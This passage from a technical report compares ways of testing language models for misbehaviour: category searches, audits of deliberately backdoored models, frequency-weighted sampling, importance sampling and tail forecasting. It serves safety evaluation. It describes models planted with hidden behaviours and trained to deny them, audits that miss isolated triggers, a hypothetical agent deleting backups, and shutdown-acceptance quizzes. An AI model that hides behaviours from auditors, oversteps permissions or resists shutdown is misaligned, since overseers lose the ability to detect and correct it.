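where r(xᵢ, yᵢ) measures how badly response yᵢ to message xᵢ violates the principle.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding high-scoring categories. One, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category generator to propose more categories like those that scored well. The model that writes the messages stays the same, which keeps the messages realistic. The researchers rewarded each category for the worst of its 16 responses, because this led to higher average scores than rewarding the average itself.

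The other method, query-category iteration, alternates between messages and categories:

1. The search tries messages from random categories and keeps the five that led to the worst responses.
2. A language model lists the attributes that these five messages have in common.
3. The search writes new messages from different subsets of that list, and some from random categories.
4. It keeps the five worst cases found so far and returns to step 2.

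Trying subsets of the list helps identify which attributes cause the failure. Each search tended to converge quickly near its starting point, so the researchers ran 15 in parallel.

### Comparison with random sampling

The study looked for surprising failures in seven models, but compared the methods with random sampling on only four of them. Random sampling drew categories from the untrained generator's usual distribution, and each method could send 102,400 messages to the target model. The researchers ran the comparison for all 12 principles only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the average rewards of the best category found for four of those principles:

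| Principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |

Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison. Reinforcement learning usually reached the highest final score, while query-category iteration needed fewer messages to get close. The scores are comparable only within a row, and they are not failure rates. If two cases differ by d points, the reward model predicts that a judge would consider the higher-scoring one worse with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). For illegal activity, the gap of 5.46 points between reinforcement learning and random sampling corresponds to a probability of 99.6%.

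The comparison allowed messages that openly ask for bad behaviour, so its results are less relevant to ordinary use. In one run, reinforcement learning found a category with more than ten attributes instructing GPT-4.1-Mini to be hostile, and the model insulted the user in Spanish. To find failures on innocent messages, Rahn and colleagues ran separate searches with a filter that gave the minimum score to any message that asked too explicitly for bad behaviour. They didn't compare these filtered searches with random sampling, so the size of the advantage on innocent messages is unknown.

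The filtered searches found failures that few people would have predicted. When users asked for a short list of business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, it often reminisced about a childhood in China.

Language, format and topic can combine to cause such failures. Rahn and colleagues report that a question about the future of technology is far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. In the Spring Festival example, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed to have a family and a past less often as the researchers removed attributes from the category. In a category that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe migrants as a problem, changing any of the four attributes made such descriptions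 less frequent.

Removing attributes one at a time doesn't prove that they interact, because the failure rate would also fall if each attribute added to it independently. A factorial experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A covering array for pairs may miss a failure that requires three attributes at once.

Adding attributes to a category usually makes the model fail more reliably but makes the category rarer. If each attribute independently applied to 10% of messages, a category with five would contain one message in 100,000, or about 26,000 a day at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025. A category with ten would contain about one message every four days. Real attributes are not independent, so developers would have to count matching messages in their own traffic to find a category's true frequency. The search covered only opening messages, not long conversations or agent work.

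### What a search can prove

A failure proves that f(c) is above zero for at least one allowed context, provided that the judge was right and the context belongs to the allowed set. Anthropic describes failures found in simulated agent settings as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents. This is sensible, because a failure found by searching doesn't show how often the model fails in use.

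Evaluators should also measure the failure again with new runs, because a search tends to pick contexts where the model failed often by chance. Suppose a search tries 1,000 contexts 16 times each, and the model has a 5% chance of failing on every try. At least one context will almost certainly show 4 or more failures, a rate of at least 25%, even though the true rate is 5% in all of them. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measure how 12 features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour, and explicitly guard against circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose a finding and to confirm it.

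An unsuccessful search doesn't rule out a failure elsewhere in S. Evaluators also can't use it to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the contexts tested were not a random sample.

Many searches also rely on near misses. If a model behaves slightly worse as a conversation approaches a dangerous topic, the search can follow the rising scores for bad behavior. But if the model behaves perfectly until the user mentions one particular employer, the scores don't help the search find that failure, and it may do no better than guessing. An unsuccessful search is therefore more informative when evaluators know how often the same method finds failures that do exist.

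### Tests with planted misbehaviour

Researchers can measure this by planting a behaviour and asking an auditor to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

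The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, another model writes varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, which suggests that it drew out traces of the training material. Identifying a behaviour this way doesn't necessarily reveal a context in which a user would encounter it.

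Access to summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to Petri's default seeds, which cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target model only about a third as often. The summaries still helped with some behaviours, raising detection of a tendency to agree with mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but they reduced detection of a strong concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37.

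Suppose evaluators believe there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and their audit would find it 35.5% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 39%, assuming the audit never raises false alarms. With a 58% detection rate, it falls to about 30%. Five independent audits with a 35.5% detection rate would reduce it to about 10% if they all found nothing, but repeated audits tend to miss the same behaviours. In one type of model, the agent with ordinary chat detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs.

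Some behaviours are hard to find because they need an unusual trigger. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and an agent testing them through ordinary chat rarely noticed. When the agent instead used a tool that made the target model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

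AuditBench's detection rates don't transfer directly to real audits. Its agents knew there was a behaviour to find, and narrow training may leave clearer traces than misbehaviour that develops during a model's normal training. But each agent could write only 25,000 tokens before it had to guess, and a stronger auditor with more time might do better. Success also varied greatly with the training method. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type future models will resemble.

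### Searching beyond the authors' expectations

Petri's default seeds are narrow, which supports the common criticism that written seeds reflect what their authors expect to go wrong. Anthropic's answer is to invite seeds from outside and brainstorm widely, including about edge cases and behaviours that only future models might show. It also recommends trying drafts on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily. This helps remove seeds that don't work, but evaluators who rely on it too heavily may discard a seed that only a future model would fail.

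A program can also evolve seeds. It runs an initial set through the auditor and judge, then has a language model alter or combine the most successful seeds to create the next set. The search can fill up with variations on its first success. To prevent this, evaluators can divide seeds into cells and keep an archive of only the best seed in each. For example, five kinds of misbehaviour and eight settings would make 40 cells. A hospital seed that scores 4 out of 10 then stays in the archive if no seed in its cell scores higher, even if the search has found twenty payroll seeds that score 9. Later changes to the hospital seed may lead to a serious failure that a search concentrating on payroll would have missed.

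The search can also give a bonus for rare behaviours, for example 1 minus the share of seeds that elicit the behaviour. If 90% of the seeds elicit deception and 5% elicit collusion, the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.95. Similar rewards for variety worked well for the persona generators of Paglieri and colleagues. It is less certain whether they also help find kinds of misbehaviour that human authors would have missed.

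Evolved seeds still depend on people's expectations, because someone has to define the cells and write the judge's instructions. If a seed leads to unfamiliar misconduct, the judge may score it low and the archive may drop it. Searches based on real messages, like that of Rahn and colleagues, depend less on what evaluators imagine but are limited by what past users happened to ask. Petri's judge has a broad category for anything concerning, which helps with unfamiliar misconduct. Evaluators should also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts, since these will include misconduct that the judge doesn't recognise.

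## Frequency of use against the worst case

Replay estimates an average and a search looks for a maximum, so the two can give very different results for the same model. A developer has to decide how to divide a limited budget between them and how much weight to give each result in the release decision.

### The argument from frequency

The case for testing in proportion to use rests on three premises:

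1. Expected harm is the frequency of each failure multiplied by its severity.
2. Representative samples measure frequency.
3. Developers can check forecasts from such samples after release.

The premise about harm is close to a definition, but a plain failure rate leaves out half of it. If s_h is the average cost of a failure in stratum h, the expected harm per session is

Σ W_h · p_h · s_h, summed over all strata.

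Suppose that in the invented four-stratum product, a failure in a long unattended task costs 1,000 times as much as any other failure:

| Stratum | Share of use | Failure rate | Share of failures | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 90% | 0.01% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Long chat | 8% | 0.2% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Tool tasks | 1.9% | 1% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Long unattended tasks with write access | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 99.1% |

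Long unattended tasks make up one session in a thousand but now account for about 99% of the expected harm. To estimate that harm as precisely as possible with 10,000 tests, evaluators should run about 9,400 of them on these tasks, compared with 148 under the Neyman allocation for the plain failure rate. So even evaluators who weight contexts by frequency of use should run most of their tests in a rare kind of context once they account for severity.

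Nobody knows the true harm ratio, but a rough figure is often enough. At a ratio of 100, long unattended tasks would still account for 92% of the harm, and at any ratio above 9 they account for more than half. A narrow severity scale can hide how much of the harm comes from these tasks. Qi and colleagues rate each scenario's severity from 1 to 5, so the worst failure counts only five times as much as the mildest. One small model failed 4 of their 24 hand-written scenarios, or 16.7%, and weighting by severity raised this only to 21%. At a ratio of 5, long unattended tasks would account for just 36% of the harm in the table.

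Sampling works for failures that are common enough. Williams and colleagues argue that, with replay, coverage depends on sample size and on how well the audit recognises misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, finding nothing new let them rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a misbehaviour at that rate would occur about 79,000 times a day.

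The best reason to prefer frequency is that developers can check their forecasts. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and the company knows this only because it made a numerical forecast and compared it with real traffic. No such comparison can confirm that a model never fails in some set of contexts. However, the check comes after release, which is soon enough to correct a chatbot that misuses its browser but too late to prevent irreversible damage.

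### The argument from the worst case

The case for searching has four premises:

1. A single event may be intolerable.
2. Attackers do not choose contexts at random.
3. Past use leaves out what a new ability makes possible.
4. The failure rates that matter are too low for any feasible sample to measure.

Frequency matters even when an event is called intolerable. People in civil aviation, for example, have long had to decide how rare a catastrophe must be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They calculate that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement is therefore a frequency, chosen with the size of the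 fleet in mind. Likewise, the chance that a language model causes at least one catastrophe depends on its failure rate and how much people use it. If the event is intolerable, the acceptable rate is lower, and it may be far below anything a developer can measure.

The premise that attackers will seek out rare failures holds wherever someone gains from a failure. Suppose a prompt occurs in one conversation in 10 million, and the model fails on it half the time. Ordinary use then produces one failure in 20 million conversations. If someone publishes the prompt and it starts to appear in one conversation in 10,000, failures become 1,000 times as common even though the model hasn't changed. But the premise gives no reason to search for failures that nobody wants, such as deleting the wrong rows of a spreadsheet.

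Past use leaves out new abilities, as Williams and colleagues concede. Evaluators who write scenarios can include a tool that no customer has had yet, but they still have to imagine what people will do with it, so a search only partly fills this gap.

### Rates too low to confirm

The premise about very low failure rates has the strongest support, most of it from older work on safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

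t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures, but only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. Observers with good reasons to trust the program can start with more confidence, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons and hardly any from the test.

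Fixing failures as testing finds them does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of only 3.6. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, and the remaining faults are harder to find and contribute less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

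Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing, and that models of how reliability improves during debugging could not avoid this problem. They extended the conclusion to systems that run several separately written versions of a program as a safeguard.

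Language models are somewhat easier to test than flight software, because a company can run thousands of copies in parallel and a chat takes seconds. But according to the formula, after a million clean replays, an observer with no prior opinion would still see only about a 1 in 2,600 chance that the next 2,627 million messages would all be clean. ChatGPT handled that many messages in a day in June 2025.

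A search may find a failure that random sampling would almost never reach, and the developer can then fix it. But a search that finds nothing can't show that the failure rate is below one in a billion either. For failures this rare and serious, developers need safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as withholding write access or requiring a person to approve each deletion.

### Objections to worst-case search

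Supporters of measuring frequency reply that every model fails somewhere if the allowed set of contexts is unlimited. This is almost literally true of language models. Unless the developer excludes unlikely words from sampling, a model gives some probability to every possible text, so f(c) is above zero for practically any context and any misbehaviour that consists of text. Testing only whether failure is possible would therefore give the same result for every model.

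This objection holds against an unlimited search, but not against one with a stated set of inputs and a stated threshold. For example, "We found no plausible customer message that makes the agent reveal an address in more than 1% of attempts" would be true of some models and false of others. Anyone reporting such a result should also give the search budget.

Another objection is that a search for failures doesn't measure how often they occur in use. Evaluators can sometimes estimate that rate afterwards, particularly for broad categories of messages like those that Rahn and colleagues search for. Suppose a search finds a category in which the model fails 30% of the time, and a count of past traffic shows that one message in 100,000 belongs to it. The category then adds 3 failures per million messages, or about 7,900 a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume. Evaluators can't make this estimate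 when the traffic doesn't exist yet, as with a new tool or an attack that nobody has published.

### What software testers learned from the same dispute

Software engineers had a similar disagreement, and some of them analyzed it mathematically. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares operational testing, which draws inputs in proportion to use, with debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to cause failures. Earlier studies had mostly compared the methods by how likely they were to find at least one failure. This paper compares them by how often the program will fail in use once its developers have fixed everything the tests found.

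The analysis divides a program's failures into regions, where a region is a set of failing inputs that a single fix removes. Let qᵢ be the probability that an input drawn from ordinary use falls in region i, and dᵢ the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, the expected failure rate is

Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)^T for debug testing, and Σ qᵢ · (1 − qᵢ)^T for operational testing.

With a single region, debug testing is better if d is greater than q, that is, if the testers' suspicions lead them to the failure more often than ordinary use would. With several regions, the testers must also find the ones that often cause failures in use. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that rarely occur in use, so the program barely improves.

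In one of their examples, a program has one large region that causes 1% of uses to fail and five small ones that cause 0.1% each. The testers run six tests and want to bring the total failure rate down from 1.5% to 1% or less. The debug testers have good instincts about the small regions and find each with probability 50%, but they have only a 1% chance of finding the large one:

| After six tests | Operational testing | Debug testing |
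|---|---|---|
| Chance of having found a failure | 9% | 97% |
| Expected failure rate after fixes | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug testers almost always have something to report, and on average they deliver a slightly better program. Yet they are less likely to reach the target, because they must find either the large region or all five small ones. A red team that judges its work by the number of failures it finds could likewise favor a method that is less likely to reach its target.

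The better method can also change as testing continues. In another example, a program has one region with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and nineteen with rates of 1 in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the large region and very bad at finding the others. After 400 tests, debug testing has the lower expected failure rate, 0.226% against 0.250%. The two methods are equal after about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 operational testing has the much lower rate, 0.07% against 0.19%. This suggests starting with a search for the failures that evaluators have good reason to suspect, then switching to samples of ordinary use. Frankl and colleagues point out that testers can't tell exactly when to switch, because that depends on the failures they haven't found.

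A testing method that does better on average may also be less predictable. Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, examine how the comparison between methods changes when programs vary in quality. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results by the same two researchers in which debug testing did better on average but left more programs with an unacceptably high failure rate.

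These results carry over to language models only in part. The calculations assume that each fix removes a whole region and causes no new failures, but developers often correct a language model by training it further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. More importantly, Frankl and colleagues measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, though they note that the analysis could be applied separately to each level of severity. A clumsy sentence that appears once in 10 million uses would distract testers, while an equally rare failure that destroys a company's records may be their most important finding of the year.

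### Guarding against a change in the weights

There is a middle position between trusting today's mix of use and preparing for any context at all. Evaluators can decide how far the mix might plausibly change, then calculate the highest failure rate that any such change could produce. Let Q_h be the future share of stratum h, and suppose that no stratum's share can grow to more than k times its current weight. The evaluators then look for the shares that maximise

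Σ Q_h · p_h, where each Q_h is at most k · W_h and the shares add up to 100%.

They can solve this by hand by raising the share of the stratum with the highest failure rate to its limit, then the next highest, until the shares total 100%. If each stratum's share in the four-stratum product may grow at most tenfold, long unattended tasks rise from 0.1% to 1%, tool tasks from 1.9% to 19%, and long chats from 8% to 80%, which leaves nothing for short chats. The overall failure rate rises about eightfold, from 0.049% to 0.40%.

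| Largest growth allowed | Short chat | Long chat | Tool tasks | Long unattended tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.049% |
| 2 times | 80% | 16% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0.088% |
| 10 times | 0% | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 100 times | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The result ranges from the average failure rate over current use, when no growth is allowed, to the failure rate of the worst stratum, when enough growth is allowed. The tenfold figure equals the average failure rate over the worst tenth of current use, which makes it easier to explain to someone who has to approve a release.

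The limit on growth is a judgement, but a factor of ten is not excessive. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who had requested a task that would take a person at least eight hours grew about twelvefold between December 2025 and May 2026. However, a consumer product is unlikely to have no short chats at all. If evaluators also assume that short chats will remain at least half of use, the worst-case failure rate falls to about 0.31%.

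If failures in long unattended tasks are 1,000 times as harmful, a tenfold limit makes the expected harm almost exactly ten times as high, and nearly all of the increase comes from those tasks. The assumption about how much that stratum grows therefore needs the most scrutiny.

This method protects only against changes in each stratum's share of use. If attackers discover one bad prompt, the failure rate within short chats may rise, but the calculation treats that rate as fixed. The calculation also leaves out any context that belongs to no stratum. Evaluators also need reasonably precise estimates of the failure rates in rare strata, which proportional sampling doesn't provide.

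### Two methods that rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll found that testing by frequency ranked models in almost the same order as searching for severe failures, which we might not expect if the two measure different things. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking decide whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned, with no fixed list of categories. They then compared this ranking with Petri scores in a chart published by Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic. Some points in the chart had no labels, so they inferred the models' names from release dates.

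Eleven models appeared in both sets. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both. If there were no ties, the rankings differ only because one model is two places higher in one than in the other.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri results, and don't know which is right. One is that WildChat results reflect a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, cheap tests on ordinary chats would provide evidence about severe failures. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about the rare, severe misconduct that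 Petri's scenarios are designed to elicit.

The cautious explanation seems the better default, because an overall score can easily hide rare failures. The two sets of scores also showed similar trends over release dates. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings would agree closely even if the tests had little else in common. WildChat was also a less reliable guide to specific behaviours. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models within each of 18 categories, the average correlation between WildChat and real use was only 0.57, although rankings of five models are noisy. A better test would compare WildChat with Petri's scores for severe misconduct alone, among models released at about the same time.

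The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, may also have favoured OpenAI's models. It was not told which model had written a response, but OpenAI's models follow similar policies, so it may have rated their answers as more acceptable. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is some reassurance, since a strong preference for OpenAI's models should have made the two rankings differ.

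Even if both methods ranked the models in the same order, that would not show that either measures the risk correctly. The better model could still fail too often to be trusted with a payment system.

### Which decisions call for which approach

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can tolerate a few failures and correct them later:

| Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether a new chat model will annoy or mislead users more often than the current one | replay of recent traffic |
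| Which reported failure to fix first | frequency in use multiplied by severity |
| Whether to let an agent delete data without approval | many tests within that stratum, plus a search for severe failures |
| Whether to release a model that attackers will target | search over everything an attacker could plausibly do |
| Whether a hospital or bank can rely on the developer's results | failure rates by stratum, reweighted to its own use and to plausible changes |
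| Whether to add a tool that no earlier model had | written scenarios and search, then a limited release with monitoring |

Many releases involve several of these decisions at once. Suppose replay predicts that a new coding agent will break rules 30% less often than its predecessor, but a search finds that it deletes backups when a routine command fails twice. The replay result is a good reason to expect fewer everyday complaints, but it doesn't offset the deletions. The developer should first find out how often that command fails twice in real use. Until then, it can release the agent but deny it permission to delete backups.

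## Estimating rare failures from small or skewed samples

A failure can be rare because its context seldom occurs, such as a routine command failing twice in a row. It can also be rare because the model seldom responds badly to a common context. Both kinds can produce the same overall failure rate, but evaluators need different tests to find them.

### Rare contexts and rare outputs

Two hypothetical customer-service models each fail in one conversation out of 10,000. Model A always fails when an account has two owners, which happens in one conversation in 10,000, and never fails otherwise. Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in every conversation.

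| Test | Failures of model A | Failures of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 random contexts, one run each | about 100 | about 100 |
| 100 random contexts, 10,000 runs each | none, with 99% probability | about 100 |
| 100 contexts that led to a failure, 100 new runs each | 10,000 | about 1 |

Evaluators who repeat a few prompts many times would almost certainly conclude that model A is safe. Testing many contexts once each measures both models' failure rates correctly, but evaluators have to rerun the failed cases to tell the two models apart. To estimate an overall rate, they should spend their runs on new contexts rather than repeats. They need repeats to measure f(c), the failure probability in a single context, and to decide on a fix. Model A's developer can route accounts with two owners to a person, but model B's developer has no particular context to block.

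In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rare outputs by asking five models 313 harmful questions. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference that did not show up with one answer per question.

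Evaluators can't measure a failure rate far below their judge's false-alarm rate unless someone checks the flagged cases. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 10,000 on average will flag at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time.

Small changes in wording can also turn a rare output into a common one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million, but for one rewrite of that question it was 19%. A failure probability measured on one wording is therefore poor evidence of how often the model would fail across everyone who might ask the same thing.

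### Correcting a skewed sample

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, evaluators need about 10 million random tests. Importance sampling can reduce this number. Evaluators draw contexts from a skewed distribution Q, in which failures are more common than in the deployment distribution P, and then correct for the difference.

The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by Q(c) in the formula for the average failure rate:

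F = Σ P(c) · f(c) = Σ Q(c) · [P(c) / Q(c)] · f(c), summed over all c in C.

The second sum is an average over contexts drawn from Q. With n tests, evaluators can estimate it as

F̂ = (1/n) · Σ [P(cᵢ) / Q(cᵢ)] · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it doesn't. This estimate is correct on average if Q gives some probability to every context in which the model can fail in use.

Suppose a stratum has 0.1% of traffic, but evaluators give it 500 of 1,000 tests and see 25 failures. Each of these tests has a weight P/Q of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 25 failures therefore add 25 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.005 percentage points, to the estimated overall failure rate. A test from the rest of traffic has a weight of about 2, so a single failure would add 0.2 points, 40 times as much as the 25 failures.

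As in stratified sampling, wrong traffic figures bias the result. If the stratum's true share is 1%, it contributes 0.05 points, and the estimate is ten times too low.

When contexts fall into strata, choosing Q means deciding how many tests each stratum gets, and Neyman allocation does this well. When Q distinguishes contexts more finely than that, it can easily undersample some of them. If Q makes a context 1,000 times rarer than it is in use, a failure there has a weight of 1,000. Most samples will miss that failure and underestimate the failure rate, while the occasional sample that includes it will greatly overestimate the rate. To limit the weights, evaluators can draw a fixed share of the sample from P itself. If 10% of the tests come from P, no weight can exceed 10.

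### Why whole conversations have no known weight

To calculate these weights, evaluators need P(c) for every context they test. For a 40-turn conversation, P(c) is the product of the probabilities of each message given the messages before it. Evaluators can get the probabilities of the replies from the target model, but nobody knows how likely a person is to write a particular message. Counting how often each conversation appears in the logs doesn't help, because almost every long conversation appears only once.

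A language model can estimate the probability of each message, but its errors multiply across a conversation. If it overestimates the probability of each of 20 user messages by 20%, its estimate for the whole conversation will be about 38 times the true probability.

Evaluators can instead weight categories. A developer can count what share of its traffic falls in a category, such as long coding sessions with write access, and give every test in that category the same weight. This assumes that the tests in a category resemble the real conversations in it. Suppose the evaluators made a tool return an error in half of the 500 tests in the example, and all 25 failures happened after such an error. If the tool fails in only 5% of such tasks in real use, the category's real failure rate is 0.5%, not 5%. The estimate is then ten times too high, even though the weight of 0.1% was correct.

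### Tasks with known probabilities

Evaluators who generate the tasks themselves know P exactly. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 equally likely versions of each problem. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures in a million, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

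Their method learns Q from the failures it finds:

1. It draws versions of a problem at random. The model answers each one several times, and the majority answer counts.
2. It raises the probability of names and numbers that appear often in the failed versions.
3. It repeats this for ten rounds, then mixes Q with the original distribution to limit the weights.
4. It multiplies each result by P/Q to estimate the overall failure rate.

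This method works when failures cluster. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The largest reduction in testing was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision. No other combination of model and template had a reduction of more than a factor of about 17. On a template where Gemini's failures were more frequent and more widely spread, the method needed almost as many tests as random sampling.

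The savings also depended on majority voting. The template with the 156-fold saving used 16 answers per problem, and with 4 answers the saving nearly disappeared. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the problems the model consistently gets wrong, so the method is much better at measuring rare contexts than rare outputs.

Alignment evaluators could build agent tasks in the same way, with blanks for the tool error, the permissions and the user's request. But they would have to weight each combination by how often it occurs in use, instead of using equal probabilities. Otherwise, they would get a precise failure rate for a mix of tasks that doesn't match actual use.

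### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Importance sampling estimates an average. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their method uses each query's f(c), which they call its elicitation probability, and has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
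3. For each of the ten highest scores, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000, this is 1/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, but it may not hold for a particular model and set of queries.

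If the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75 and the logarithms are natural:

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (the test) | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.63% |

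The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which is estimated from only ten queries. If the factor were 0.65 instead of 0.75, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 2.2%.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether Claude models would give dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested with 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

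The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts in that average were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That is an important improvement for safety.

Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75% of the time.

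They also tested misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown. For these tests, they varied the system prompt instead of the user's query. Their estimates of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no test prompt had made that choice more likely than not. The option a model chooses in a quiz may differ from what it does as an agent.

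All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, for example because attackers adapt to the model.

The method can also fail when the distribution stays the same. Suppose one query in 50,000 mentions a particular employer and always makes the model misbehave, while all other queries are almost harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it. If it does, a line through the ten highest scores won't reflect the risk. But a deployment of 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including it. Like searches that rely on near misses, these forecasts can't reveal an isolated trigger.

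Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with their 7,725 rewritten questions. They measured 30% of the questions and successfully predicted how likely the rest were to include a query above a given risk. But they split the questions at random, so nearly every question in the rest had a rewrite among those measured, and the result is weak evidence about new subjects.

### Reweighting a model's outputs

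Importance sampling is much easier when the prompt is fixed and only the output varies. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which anyone with full access to the model can calculate. Evaluators can therefore sample outputs from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and calculate each output's weight exactly.

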